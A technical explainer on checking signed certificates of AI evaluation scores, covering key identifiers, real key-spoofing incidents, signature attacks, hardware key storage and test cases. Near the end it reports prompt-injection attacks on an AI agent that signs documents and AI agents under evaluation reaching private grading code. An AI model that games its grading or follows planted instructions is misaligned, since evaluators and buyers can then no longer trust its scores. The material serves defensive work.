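Some of the steps could go in another order. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a similar check for AI agents that connect to outside tools. Each tool server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be, and the agent's software checks the statement before using any tool. Metere's program looks up the key, its expiry date and its permissions before it checks the signature. This is safe because the later signature check covers the fields the program has already read. The advantage of the order above is that the hospital doesn't read the record until it knows that Calder signed it.

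### Parsing and the choice of method

Strict parsing means refusing any file that two programs could read differently. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, lists rules for doing this with signed messages between AI agents. The text must be valid UTF-8 with no duplicate field names, whole numbers must stay within the range that JSON programs store exactly, and nesting can be at most 128 levels deep. Ghosh wrote two separate checking programs and compared them on 879 messages. The programs disagreed on five, all involving numbers like 1e400, which one read as infinity and the other reported as an error. After Ghosh added a rule against such numbers, the programs agreed on all 926 messages in the final set.

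A certificate format also needs a rule for unknown fields. In Metere's format, the signature covers only a fixed list of fields. Under the written rules, verifiers should ignore any others, but the published schema forbids them, so two programs could both follow Metere's document and treat the same file differently. Calder's signature covers the whole payload, so adding a field to the record invalidates the signature.

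Step 3 takes both the key and the signature method from the program's store. If the program read the method from the certificate instead, a forger could specify HMAC, a common message authentication code, and compute the tag using Calder's public key as the shared secret. The program would compute the same tag from its stored copy of that key and accept the certificate. Several libraries for login tokens had this flaw.

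*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for signed records of AI decisions, requires the verifier to take both the signature method and the key from its own settings. The records have a field that names the method, but only for information. If that field disagrees with the settings, the verifier may add a warning but does not try other methods.

### Why an unknown key ends the check

If the store has no entry for the identifier, the program must not use a key from inside the certificate instead, because a forger can put one there. Continuing with a warning is not much better. A warning such as "signature valid, key not recognised" makes the problem sound minor, but anyone can make a signature that passes under their own key, so "signature valid" is no evidence that the certificate is genuine.

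A forger also chooses the identifier, and can write one the program doesn't know, such as "calder-2026-z". If the program is more lenient with unknown keys than with known ones, forgers will use unknown ones.

Metere's software has two modes. The strict mode refuses a server that fails any check. It also locks the list of trusted keys once the software has started, so nothing that happens during a check can add a key. The open mode, meant for adding the checks to an existing system, gives a warning and lets the operator continue. Even then, the program never returns "OK" after a failed check, so other software can't treat the warning as a pass. This matters in a hospital, where another program may read only the final result.

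Abak distinguishes a check that failed from one that the verifier couldn't carry out. Neither result counts as a pass. A check with an unknown key is of the second kind, because the certificate may well be genuine. A record without an accepted key can reach only AIREP's lowest level, which means that its parts are consistent with each other. Abak notes that an attacker can produce a whole series of records at this level.

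The same rule applies to step 8. If the developer runs Heron-2 on its own servers, the hospital has no files to hash, and the program should report that it skipped this check. Ghosh's verifier lists every check that the caller skipped, and a receiver must not act on a result unless that list is empty. The hospital may still buy a hosted model, but a person should make that decision, knowing that nobody has matched the certificate to the model.

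### How issuers make key identifiers

Calder makes up a label to identify a key, but some issuers compute the identifier from the key itself, so everyone who has the key gets the same identifier.

RFC 7638, an internet standard for JSON keys, defines a thumbprint. The program keeps only the fields that define the key, sorts them, removes the spaces and hashes the result with SHA-256. For Calder's key, the text to hash is

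```
{"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"T3vR8k..."}
```

The thumbprint is 256 bits long, or 43 characters in the usual encoding. It is computed without labels such as `kid`, so renaming a key doesn't change its thumbprint.

X.509 certificates have one field that identifies the owner's key and another that identifies the key that signed the certificate. Each identifier is commonly the 160-bit SHA-1 hash of the public key. The identifiers help a program find the right certificate when an authority has several keys. Path validation in RFC 5280 then checks the signature with the key itself, not the identifier.

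In Ghosh's protocol the identifier is much shorter. It is the first four bytes of

SHA-256(name + line break + the byte 01 + public key),

written as eight characters such as 0bb91e66. The verifier's settings may contain only one Ed25519 key for each name, so the name alone determines which key to use.

In all of these systems, the identifier is used only to select a key. The hospital could do without it by trying each of its thirty stored keys in turn, which would take a few milliseconds. Either way, only keys in the store can be used to check a certificate.

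The program should only compare identifiers as plain text. Some programs have used the identifier as a file name to find the key. An attacker could then set the identifier to the path of a file whose contents they knew, and the program would use those contents as the key. The store should also refuse to load two keys with the same identifier. Two testing firms could easily both pick "prod-2026", and if the second entry overwrote the first, the first firm's genuine certificates would fail.

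### What a matching identifier is worth

A four-byte identifier has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A forger who wants a key with the same identifier as Calder's has to generate about that many keys on average. At a million keys a second this takes

4,294,967,296 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 4,295 seconds,

or about 72 minutes. For an eight-byte identifier, the number of tries is 2⁶⁴, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years.

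Suppose the developer of Heron-2 uses the 72 minutes to get a key whose identifier matches Calder's, signs a certificate for 912 right answers with it, and sends the certificate to the hospital. The program looks up the identifier, finds Calder's real key in the store, and checks the signature with that key. The check fails. The developer could have got the same result immediately by copying Calder's identifier next to a signature from any other key.

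A match is harmful when the verifier fetches keys by identifier or when people use the identifier to recognise a key. This happened with PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email. PGP users publish their keys on public key servers, and for years they referred to a key by the last 32 bits of its fingerprint, called the short ID. According to Motherboard's *Wave of Spoofed Encryption Keys Shows Weakness in PGP*, many people listed their short ID on social media so that others could check they had the right key.

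In 2014 Eric Swanson and Richard Klafter made a matching key for every short ID in PGP's "strong set", a large group of users who have vouched for each other's keys, as The Register's *EVIL researchers dupe EVERY 32 bit GPG print* (2014) reported. The project's own page, Evil 32's *Check Your GPG Fingerprints*, says each key took four seconds on a graphics card. That is about a billion tries a second, a thousand times faster than in the calculation above. Key servers accepted the false keys, and GPG, a free version of PGP, did not warn users when keys shared a short ID. A support request, *32bit key ids are not secure* (2014), describes how a user who asked for a key by its short ID could get both the real one and the false one.

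In 2016 somebody uploaded the false keys to a widely used key server at MIT. The Register (2016) quotes an estimate of about 20,000. It also shows the fingerprints of two keys in the name of Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer:

```
Real: 647F 2865 4894 E3BD 4571 99BE 38DB BDC8 6092 693E
Fake: 497C 48CE 16B9 26E9 3F49 6301 2736 5DEA 6092 693E
```

Only the last eight characters match, but they make up the short ID. Linus Torvalds, whose key also had a double, told Motherboard that short IDs were "completely useless". Swanson made revocation certificates for all the false keys, declaring them invalid.

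Software has also confused keys that share a short ID. *Stop it with those short PGP key IDs* (2016) describes an impostor's key with the same short ID as a real one. A public service looks for chains of users who have vouched for each other. It compared keys by short ID, even when someone entered the full fingerprint, and reported three chains of trust leading to the impostor.

A longer identifier helps, but 64 bits is less than it seems. At the graphics card's speed, matching a given 64-bit identifier would take about 540 years, so a thousand cards could do it in about 200 days. Making two keys that match each other is far easier, because any pair will do. It takes about

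√(π/2 × 2⁶⁴) ≈ 5.4 billion keys,

or an hour and a half at a million a second. *The Long Key ID Collider* (2019) presents such a pair. A participant in *Collision attack against long Key Ids*, a discussion on the GPG mailing list, accepts that people can easily make these pairs but sees no practical attack based on them. That seems right for a hospital with its own stored keys. Both keys in the pair belong to whoever made them, so neither one matches Calder's.

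A hospital that does fetch keys by identifier should use the full 256-bit thumbprint, taken from its contract with Calder.

### A valid key used outside its scope

Step 6 checks what a key is allowed to sign. This step is easy to leave out because a program without it works correctly on every genuine certificate.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the damage that omission can do. Microsoft's email services let users in when they present a signed token. Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer accounts and for the accounts of companies and governments. Storm-0558, a group the board links to the Chinese government, obtained a consumer key from 2016 and used it to sign its own tokens, which the business email service accepted.

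The intruders read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed unusual access on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the intruders were signing tokens with one of its own keys. When the board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

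The signatures on the tokens were mathematically valid, and the key was a real Microsoft key, but it should have worked only for consumer mail. A passage from the review quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog traces the flaw to a single address that Microsoft had set up, as a convenience for customers, to list the active signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. A program that accepted any key on that list would accept a consumer key for business mail. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the board's conclusion that the stolen key and the flaw together opened "essentially any Exchange Online account".

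The forged tokens would also have failed if the email service had enforced the key's original retirement date. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, more than two years before the attack, but put this off because of difficulties with its consumer key systems.

The hospital would make a similar mistake if its program accepted a test result for Heron-2 signed with a key meant for infusion-pump software. With the `may_sign`, `issuer` and `tests` fields in the store, the program reports `OUT_OF_SCOPE` instead.

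In Metere's trust store, each key has a field listing the sensitivity levels it can be used to approve. Two of the three keys in the development version can approve servers only for the two lowest levels. If one of those keys signs a statement that a server may handle restricted data, the program rejects the statement even though the signature is valid. The limits have to be in the verifier's store because if Calder's certificate listed the tests Calder's key could certify, anyone with the private key could change the list.

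### A second key that fits an existing signature

With some methods, a signature does not identify a single record and key, though people often assume it does. Ayer (2015), in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt*, shows how to construct a key under which an existing RSA signature is valid for a new message.

The earlier small RSA example shows this. Calder's public key was (33, 3), the toy digest of the score, 81.2, was 20, and the signature was 26.

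- The developer changes the score to 93.1. 931 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 33, so the new digest is 7.
- It subtracts the digest from the signature: 26 − 7 = 19.
- It presents (19, 1) as the public key.
- To check, the program raises 26 to the 1st power and divides by 19. The remainder is 7, which matches the digest.

The signature is still Calder's 26, but it now passes the check for a score of 93.1. A key with an exponent of 1 is absurd, since signing with it leaves the number unchanged. Ayer found that the Go programming language's RSA library accepted such keys anyway. With more work, an attacker can build a valid key that every RSA program would accept, although its exponent will look unusual to a person.

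Let's Encrypt issues website certificates automatically. In an early version of its procedure, the owner of a domain signed a statement with an account key and published the signature in the domain's public records. Let's Encrypt checked the signature with the account key and looked for the same signature in the records. An attacker could find a signature that someone else had published, create an account key that verified it, and get a certificate for that person's domain.

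Ayer reported this in August 2015, before browsers trusted Let's Encrypt's certificates. Let's Encrypt soon stopped people from switching account keys partway through the procedure, so an attacker could no longer pick a suitable key. The designers then changed the procedure so that the domain's owner publishes a hash of the account key and a random token instead of a signature.

A hospital that checks certificates with its stored key is safe from this attack because the check doesn't use the developer's new key. But suppose a regulator published a register of the signatures on all genuine certificates, and a program accepted any certificate whose signature was in the register and verified with the attached key. The developer could then put Calder's registered signature on a certificate with a false score and attach the new key.

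Calder can prevent this by including an identifier of its own key in the signed record, if the identifier is a full thumbprint and the verifier compares it with the key it is using. To pass that check, the developer would need a record containing the new key's thumbprint. But the developer has to build that key from the record's digest, and adding the thumbprint changes the digest. A label like "calder-2026-a" doesn't give this protection, because the developer can leave it in the record whatever key it uses. So Calder would do better to put the thumbprint in `key_id` and keep the readable label for the hospital's own notes.

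Ed25519 gives some protection by itself because it hashes the public key together with the record, but this protection depends on the verifier refusing a few bad keys.

### Ed25519 keys that accept any signature

In the small-number version of Ed25519, the verifier checks that

2ˢ = *R* × *A*ʰ (as remainders after division by 23),

where (*R*, *s*) is the signature, *A* is the public key and *h* is the hash. Suppose *A* is 1. Then *A*ʰ is 1 for every record, and the hash no longer has any effect. The signature (1, 0) passes for every record, because 2⁰ = 1 and 1 × 1ʰ = 1.

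The real Ed25519 curve has a point that behaves like this 1, and seven more that are nearly as bad. Cryptographers call them points of small order. Ghosh warns that many libraries don't check for them. If one gets into a trust store, anybody can sign any record under it without a private key.

A forger would have trouble getting such a key into the hospital's store under Calder's name. The key is more likely to come from an issuer that wants to be able to disown its certificates. A dishonest testing firm could register a weak key, sign inflated scores for its clients, and later point out that anyone could have signed them. The hospital should therefore test each key when adding it to the store.

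Ghosh's protocol has several more rules for Ed25519, because libraries handle unusual cases differently. One is that the number *s* must be below a fixed limit. In the miniature, the powers of 2 repeat every 11, so if the signature (9, 4) on Calder's record passes, (9, 15) does too. Nobody can use this second signature to change the score. But if the hospital blocked a withdrawn certificate by listing its exact signature, the developer could present the certificate with the second one. Requiring *s* to be below 11 rules out (9, 15).

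Another rule specifies which of two versions of the checking equation to use. The versions agree on honestly made signatures but can differ on specially constructed ones, so without this rule two hospitals could get different results for the same certificate. Ghosh also requires each value to have only one base64 encoding, so that nobody can change a signature's text without changing its bytes.

### Choosing the rules before reading the certificate

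A certificate that passes every step may still not meet the hospital's requirement, which might be a score of at least 80% on revision 3.1 of Calder's clinical test. The hospital has to set that requirement independently of the certificate.

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, state this rule for remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs evidence about the software it is running. Every hardware maker has its own format for the evidence, so in TrustMee the evidence comes with a small program that reads it. The verifier runs that program in isolation from the rest of its system. If the program reports that the evidence comes from an Intel processor, the verifier must not use that report to select its rules for Intel processors, because a malicious program could report the same thing. The verifier has to choose the rules independently and then check, from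 the program's digest or the key used to sign it, that those rules allow the program.

TrustMee runs programs from unknown signers, but gives them little computing time and no network access. A program's answer is acceptable only if the chosen rules allow the program or its signer, so running these programs is not an exception to the refusal of foreign keys.

The hospital would be at risk if its purchasing system used the certificate's `test` field to choose which requirements to apply. Calder might also offer a short quiz on drug names, for which the hospital requires only 60%. The developer could send a genuine certificate for the quiz, and the system would apply the quiz's requirements and approve Heron-2 for clinical use. The system should take the requirements from the purchase order and refuse a certificate for any other test.

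### A trial of offline checking

The procedure can run without a network if the store and the revocation list are already on the computer. Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, tested offline checking on a related kind of record. Their system records what happened when AI agents worked together through Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. It uses a hash tree to compute one digest over all the entries and signs a receipt for that digest with Ed25519. An investigator later checks the receipt with a key from a separate trust store, confirms the digests, and only then looks for signs of an attack.

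The test used 240 recorded runs covering six kinds of suspicious behaviour. Each kind had 20 runs with the behaviour and 20 matching runs without it. In every run, a small language model chose an action from a permitted list. The checking program had no labels showing which runs were suspicious. It flagged all 120 suspicious runs and none of the others, and every receipt passed.

On a laptop, the median check took 1.61 milliseconds, and 95% took less than about 16 milliseconds. In a separate experiment, the researchers timed 3,500 checks on records of seven sizes. The median rose from 0.46 milliseconds for 10 digests to 30.85 milliseconds for 1,000. Calder's log also has 1,000 entries, so an auditor has no reason to skip a full check to save time.

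The trial is weaker evidence that the program catches forgeries. All the recordings had valid signatures, and Alshammari and colleagues did not systematically alter recordings after signing to test whether the program would refuse them. They also point out that an offline verifier can't detect that a key was revoked after the verifier's last update. It also can't determine from the signed date whether a newer record exists.

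### Test cases for the hospital's program

To test for forgeries, Metere starts with one valid statement and changes one thing at a time. A correct program accepts two of the eleven published cases and refuses the other nine, each for a stated reason. The hospital can do the same with the certificate for 812 right answers out of 1,000. It doesn't have Calder's private key, so it generates a test key pair and puts the public key in a test store under Calder's name.

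In the table, the date is 1 December 2026 and the hospital has the genuine files of Heron-2. Unless otherwise noted, the record is signed with the test key after the change.

| | Change | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | ACCEPT |
| 2 | A stranger's public key attached beside the genuine signature | ACCEPT |
| 3 | `correct` appears twice, as 812 and 912 | MALFORMED |
| 4 | Envelope's key identifier changed to "calder-2026-z" | UNKNOWN_KEY |
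| 5 | As in 4, but signed with a stranger's key, which is attached | UNKNOWN_KEY |
| 6 | Signed with a stranger's key under Calder's identifier | BAD_SIGNATURE |
| 7 | `correct` raised from 812 to 912 after signing | BAD_SIGNATURE |
| 8 | One bit of the signature flipped | BAD_SIGNATURE |
| 9 | Payload type changed to Calder's type for draft results | OUT_OF_SCOPE |
| 10 | `issuer` changed to another testing firm | OUT_OF_SCOPE |
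| 11 | `test` changed to one that the store does not list for this key | OUT_OF_SCOPE |
| 12 | Key marked as revoked in the store | KEY_REVOKED |
| 13 | Key's last valid date in the store moved to 30 November 2026 | KEY_EXPIRED |
| 14 | `expires` moved to 30 November 2026 | CERTIFICATE_EXPIRED |
| 15 | One byte of the model's weights changed | MODEL_MISMATCH |
| 16 | No model files supplied | MODEL_NOT_CHECKED |
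| 17 | Test key in the store replaced with a point of small order | Store refuses to load the key |

Case 2 shows whether the program uses attached keys. The genuine signature fails under the stranger's key, so a program that reports `BAD_SIGNATURE` must have used that key. A hospital that refuses all attached keys it hasn't stored would expect a refusal here instead. Case 5 detects the fault in Authlib, the Python library that used the attached key when it didn't recognise an identifier.

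The reason for each refusal matters as much as the refusal. If somebody forgets to sign the changed record in case 10, the program refuses the certificate with `BAD_SIGNATURE`, and the test does not show whether the program compares issuers.

Metere also had a language model write forged statements, and the program refused all 14,378 that were readable as JSON. The large number adds little evidence, because the model had no private key and so had almost no chance of producing a valid signature. The smaller set of deliberate changes was more useful because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version of the program, which did not properly tie a server's statement to the server's address. An attacker could have copied a genuine statement and presented it from a different server. The hospital's equivalent is case 15, in which a genuine certificate arrives with the wrong model.

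## Keeping the issuing key and deciding who holds it

When a certificate passes every check, the hospital knows that somebody used Calder's private key, but not who. The certificate can therefore be trusted only as far as Calder controls who can use the key. A thief with the key could sign a false record of 912 right answers for Heron-2, and it would pass every check. Storm-0558 forged Microsoft's login tokens this way. A Calder employee with access to the key could also sign a false record to please a client.

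### Generating the key

A private key has to be unpredictable. Suppose Calder's program started its random number generator from the clock, in whole seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so an attacker who makes a million keys a second could produce every key the program might have made that year in

31,536,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 seconds,

and pick out the one that matches Calder's public key. The weak key would look normal and pass every test.

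If Calder generates the key on a laptop and then moves it somewhere safer, a copy may survive on the laptop's disk or in its backups. It is better to generate the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that creates keys, stores them and uses them to sign. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) advises that an HSM include an approved random number generator. It is a draft of the sixth revision of NIST's main guidance on keys, open for comment until February 2026. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises following the fifth revision, from 2020, until NIST finishes the new one.

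### An offline root and a working key

Calder can copy Northgate's arrangement by keeping a root key offline in a safe and taking it out perhaps once a year to sign a new working key. Calder would then use the working key to sign the evaluation certificates.

Hospitals store the root's public key as their trust anchor. If somebody steals the working key, Calder takes the root key from the safe and signs a new working key, and the hospitals keep the same trust anchor. This arrangement requires Calder to guard a second key and the hospitals' programs to check a short chain of signatures. A firm with three customers could reasonably skip the root and, after a theft, give each customer a new public key in person.

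### A file, a cloud service or a hardware module

The cheapest place to keep the working key is a file. Anyone who reads the file once can keep a copy of the key, and Calder may never find out. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) lists other places where software can read a key, such as environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts). A password vault helps less than it seems to, because it passes the key to the signing program, and a copy of that program's memory will contain the key.

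An HSM keeps the key inside. Calder's program sends it the bytes to sign and gets back a signature. An HSM can also import an existing key, but Sambrook and Sovio note that the strongest guarantee applies only to keys that the device generated itself. NIST's guidance describes four security levels for such modules:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts. The surrounding computer and building protect the key. |
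| 2 | Seals or locks that show tampering. Operators log in by role. |
| 3 | The module detects and responds to tampering. Operators log in as individuals. Keys enter or leave only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel or in separate parts. |
| 4 | The module very probably detects a break-in from any direction and erases its keys. Operators need two kinds of identification. |

Level 3 seems right for Calder. At level 2, a broken seal may reveal a theft only after it has happened, and shared logins would make it hard to tell which employee signed what.

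Many ordinary computers already contain a cheaper alternative, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Barker and Barker warn that TPMs vary widely in how secure they are. A separate TPM chip may be as strong as a level 2 or 3 module, while a TPM simulated in software is no safer than any other program.

A cloud key service rents out access to a hardware module over the network. Nobody can carry the key out of Calder's office, and a small firm doesn't have to buy and maintain the device. But anyone who takes over a cloud account that is allowed to use the key can sign as Calder, and Calder has to trust the provider's staff as well as its own.

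Barker and Barker discourage backups of private signing keys in most cases and rule out archiving them. Losing such a key does little harm, because hospitals can still check old certificates with the public key and Calder can generate a new pair, whereas every extra copy could be stolen. Losing the root key would be more disruptive, because replacing it means reaching every hospital.

### Splitting the root among five people

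Calder can protect the root against both theft and loss by dividing it into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign. The small-number version of Ed25519 can show how. Calder's private key there was 7, and the signing arithmetic used remainders after division by 11. Calder picks two random numbers, which happen to be 3 and 3, and gives holder number *x* the remainder of

7 + 3*x* + 3*x*².

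| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, and its value at *x* = 0 is the private key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third:

3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 10 = 7.

Other groups of three use other multipliers.

A thief who steals shares 1 and 2 can work out that the key is 6 − 9 plus the third share. But that share could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different key. All 11 keys are still equally likely, so the thief has learned nothing about the key. The thief now needs only one more share, though, so Calder should split the key again with new random numbers, which doesn't change the public key, and have the holders destroy their old shares.

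If Calder loses three shares, the two remaining holders can't recover the root key, just as that thief couldn't. Old certificates can still be checked, and Calder can still sign new ones with the working key, but it can't vouch for another working key. To do that, it has to generate a new root key and get the public half to every hospital.

Recombining the shares puts the whole key on one computer, where somebody could copy it. Threshold signing avoids this. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 want to sign the record from the earlier example, whose hash was 3.

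- Each multiplies their share by its multiplier. This gives 6, 2 and 10, since −9 leaves remainder 2.
- Each picks a one-time secret number, say 2, 9 and 5. They publish 2², 2⁹ and 2⁵, which leave 4, 6 and 9 when divided by 23. Multiplied together, these leave 9.
- Each adds three times their number from the first step to their one-time number. The results are 20, 15 and 35, which leave 9, 4 and 2 when divided by 11.
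- These add up to 15, which leaves 4.

The signature is (9, 4), the same one Calder produced alone with the key 7, and nobody has assembled the key. Real protocols such as FROST add steps to stop a dishonest holder from using one signing session to forge a signature on another record.

A split key produces an ordinary signature, so the hospital's program doesn't need to change. But the signature doesn't show which officials signed, so Calder has to record that. With TUF's separate keys, anyone can see which officials signed, but the program has to count signatures.

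Getting three people together for every certificate would be slow, so the method suits the root key better than the working key. Who holds the shares matters more than the arithmetic of the split. If all five holders work for the same manager, the hospital is still unprotected against misuse by Calder, although the split does protect Calder from thieves. If Calder's staff hold only two shares and outsiders hold the other three, Calder can't use the root key without an outsider's agreement.

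### Recording every signature

Barker and Barker want organisations to log everything that happens to a key, from its creation to its destruction, and to trace each access to a person, device or program. They extend this to shares of a split key. The log helps show when a key was stolen, and staff who know about the log are less likely to misuse the key.

For the working key, each log entry should give the time, the caller and the digest of the signed record. Calder can then compare the number of signatures the module has made with the number of certificates in its own files. If there are 413 signatures and 412 certificates, Calder can't account for one signature. This comparison works only if the key can't leave the module, because a thief with a copy could sign elsewhere without leaving an entry.

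An insider could also edit the log. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens plans for editing human genomes and keeps a log in which each entry includes a digest of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone in full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the digests that follow, or cut off the end, since a shortened chain is still valid. The remedy is to give an outside party the latest digest and the number of entries, which Calder could send to its customers every Friday.

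### Nikon's cameras and the problem of misuse

Keeping a key in hardware stops people from copying it but not from using it. As Sambrook and Sovio put it, any request that arrives through a valid session succeeds, whatever the owner intended.

Nikon's Z6 III camera had this problem. It could sign photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where images come from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got it to sign a picture it had not taken. He inserted a memory card holding a picture from another camera, then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to combine that picture with a new shot taken with the lens cap on. Because the new shot was black, the result was the old picture with a valid new signature, and an online checking tool accepted it.

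PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Owners who didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's service could still sign pictures, and the available checking tools ignored revocation by default. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* accurately calls the trick a misuse of the multiple-exposure function. The camera never checked that the whole picture had come from its own sensor, so Horshack got the signature without extracting a key or breaking the signature method.

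### What to check before signing a score

Calder would repeat Nikon's mistake if its signing service accepted finished records from the test computer. Anyone who could log in to that computer could send a made-up record with 912 right answers, and the service would sign it, however well its HSM protected the key.

Sambrook and Sovio studied a similar case, in which an AI agent asks a hardware keystore to sign documents and an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without extra checks, and never with all of the researchers' checks in place. In the most dependable check, the operator registers the digest of the intended document before the agent starts, and the service refuses to sign anything else. If nobody can know the document in advance, a person has to approve it. A language model that judged whether each request matched the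 user's wishes approved the wrong document in all 60 trials when the file had a plausible name.

A score is partly predictable in this sense. Calder knows the model, the test and the prompts before the run, but it doesn't know how many answers will be right. The signing service can register the first group and work out the rest itself:

1. Before the run, a Calder employee registers the digests of the model, test and prompts. The service assigns the attempt number from its own count.
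2. After the run, the test computer sends Heron-2's answers. It doesn't send a score.
3. The service checks that there is exactly one answer to each of the 1,000 questions.
4. It marks the answers against its own copy of the answer key, finds 812 right, and fills in the record.
5. A second employee approves the record, and the service signs it once.

A bribed employee at the test computer could still swap in answers from a better model. Calder can make that harder by having one person register the test and another run it.

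Keita and Homan made the opposite choice when they built a signing service for research papers. A program on the author's computer monitors the experiment, and the signing service receives only a 64-character digest of the resulting report. This keeps data private, but the service can't check the scores itself and has to rely on the monitoring program. Keita and Homan accept that an author who has altered the operating system can feed that program false readings.

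### Keeping the key away from the model

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached private grading code on the company's computers. Such an agent may also be able to reach a signing key on the same network and use it to certify itself.

The signing key, the answer key and the marking program all have to be outside the environment under test. An agent that can change the marking can raise its own score without the signing key, and Calder may then sign the result in good faith. Only the model's answers should cross the boundary, and the signing service should treat them purely as data. Coding tests are harder, since marking them means running code that the model wrote. Calder should run that code on a third, isolated computer that can report results but can't request signatures.

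### Build systems and short-lived keys

Many teams use a build server to run their tests automatically whenever somebody changes the code. Developers often give the server a signing key as an environment variable, which every step of the job can read. If Calder's test program uses forty outside libraries, a malicious update to any of them could send the key to an attacker. The server should instead request signatures from a separate signing service.

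Sigstore, the open-source signing project behind the DSSE library, removes the long-lived key altogether:

1. The signing program generates a new key pair in memory.
2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub.
3. Sigstore's authority checks the login and issues a public-key certificate that ties the new key to the account name for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the record, a public log notes the signature and the time, and the program discards the private key.

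The hospital stores Sigstore's root keys, the account name it expects the signer to use (such as `evals@calder.example`) and the login provider for that account. It checks the certificate chain, the account name and the log's evidence that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the signing certificate was valid.

Calder then has no signing key for anyone to steal later, but the hospital has to trust the login provider not to let the wrong person in and Sigstore's authority not to issue a false certificate. The biggest risk is that anyone who takes over Calder's account can sign as Calder. On a build server, the "account" is usually a specific script in a code repository, so whoever can change the script can sign. The log gives Calder a chance to notice, if somebody there watches it for signatures Calder didn't make. As Keita and Homan point out, Sigstore ties a file to the process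 that released it, which is different from tying a score to the run that produced it.

Sigstore suits a developer that signs its own results from a build server. An independent evaluator that issues a few hundred certificates a year is probably better off keeping its key in a hardware security module (HSM), because its customers then depend on fewer outside companies.

### Test keys that reach production

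Keys that programmers use to build and test a system sometimes stay in place when it goes live. BioFirewall signs a "passport" for each genome-editing plan, and by default it uses a development key that it generates at installation and keeps in the same program as the screening. Any passport signed with this default key is marked as such. The marker is inside the signed part, so nobody without the key can remove it, and a verifier can refuse the passport without knowing anything else about where it came from.

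The marker works well against accidents but less well against someone who has the development key, who could write and sign a new passport without the marker. BioFirewall also relies on whoever installs it to refuse marked passports, so a verifier that ignores the marker will accept them. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and describe what a real deployment needs, none of which they have built: a key outside the screening program, signing as a separate service, verification by a party that can't sign, and procedures for replacing and revoking keys.

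Calder can get the same protection by giving test records their own payload type, which hospitals leave out of their trust stores. The test system also needs its own key, which should never enter a hospital's working trust store. The hospital must also keep out the test key pair it generated to try out its checking program. Its test store lists that pair's public key under Calder's name, so if someone copies the test store to the live system, anyone with the private key can issue certificates that the system accepts as Calder's.

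### Who should hold the key

All these precautions protect the key from people who shouldn't use it. The hospital also has to consider the people who may.

| Holder | Incentive | Access to the model | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains directly from a high score | Complete | Customers and courts, if the lie comes out |
| Paid evaluator | Wants repeat business and a good name | Whatever the developer allows | Clients, and an accreditor if there is one |
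| Hosting platform | Wants popular models and busy leaderboards | Complete for open-weight models | Its owners and users |
| Public body | Has nothing to sell, but may face political pressure | Depends on the law | Government and courts |
| Conference | Wants sound papers, and plenty of them | Whatever authors submit | Its research community |

Keita and Homan argue that an author must never hold the key that certifies the author's own results, because the author could then certify anything. They want an independent service run by a party with no stake in whether a conference accepts the paper, preferably a non-profit without restrictive financial ties to any laboratory, company or university. The argument applies even more strongly to Heron-2's developer, which stands to gain a sale.

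Keita and Homan answer several objections. One is cost, to which they reply that an author only has to put a short command in front of the usual one. That is fair for recording a run the author was going to do anyway, but an evaluator like Calder has to repeat the whole test with its own staff and computers. Another objection is that companies won't reveal how their systems work. Keita and Homan offer a minimal record with little more than the final scores, dates, software versions and random seeds, which makes participation easier but provides less evidence.

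Keita and Homan take most seriously the worry that one signing service would have too much power over which results count as legitimate. They propose having several independent services and making signatures advisory, so that a conference could still accept an unsigned paper. But their own timetable ends with conferences rejecting unsigned papers or giving them extra scrutiny. At that point, a service that refused to sign, or was just out of order, could determine whether a paper was accepted. Having several services would ease the problem only if authors could freely switch between them. Keita and Homan also run a signing service of this kind, so they have an interest in its adoption.

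Paid evaluators don't have the developer's direct conflict of interest, but they depend on its goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had an agreement with OpenAI for five business days to examine a model called Astra but received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 are often necessary. METR, another non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that it has reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies because it receives access to unreleased models and free computing. Accenture, which has staff inside Anthropic as evaluators, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

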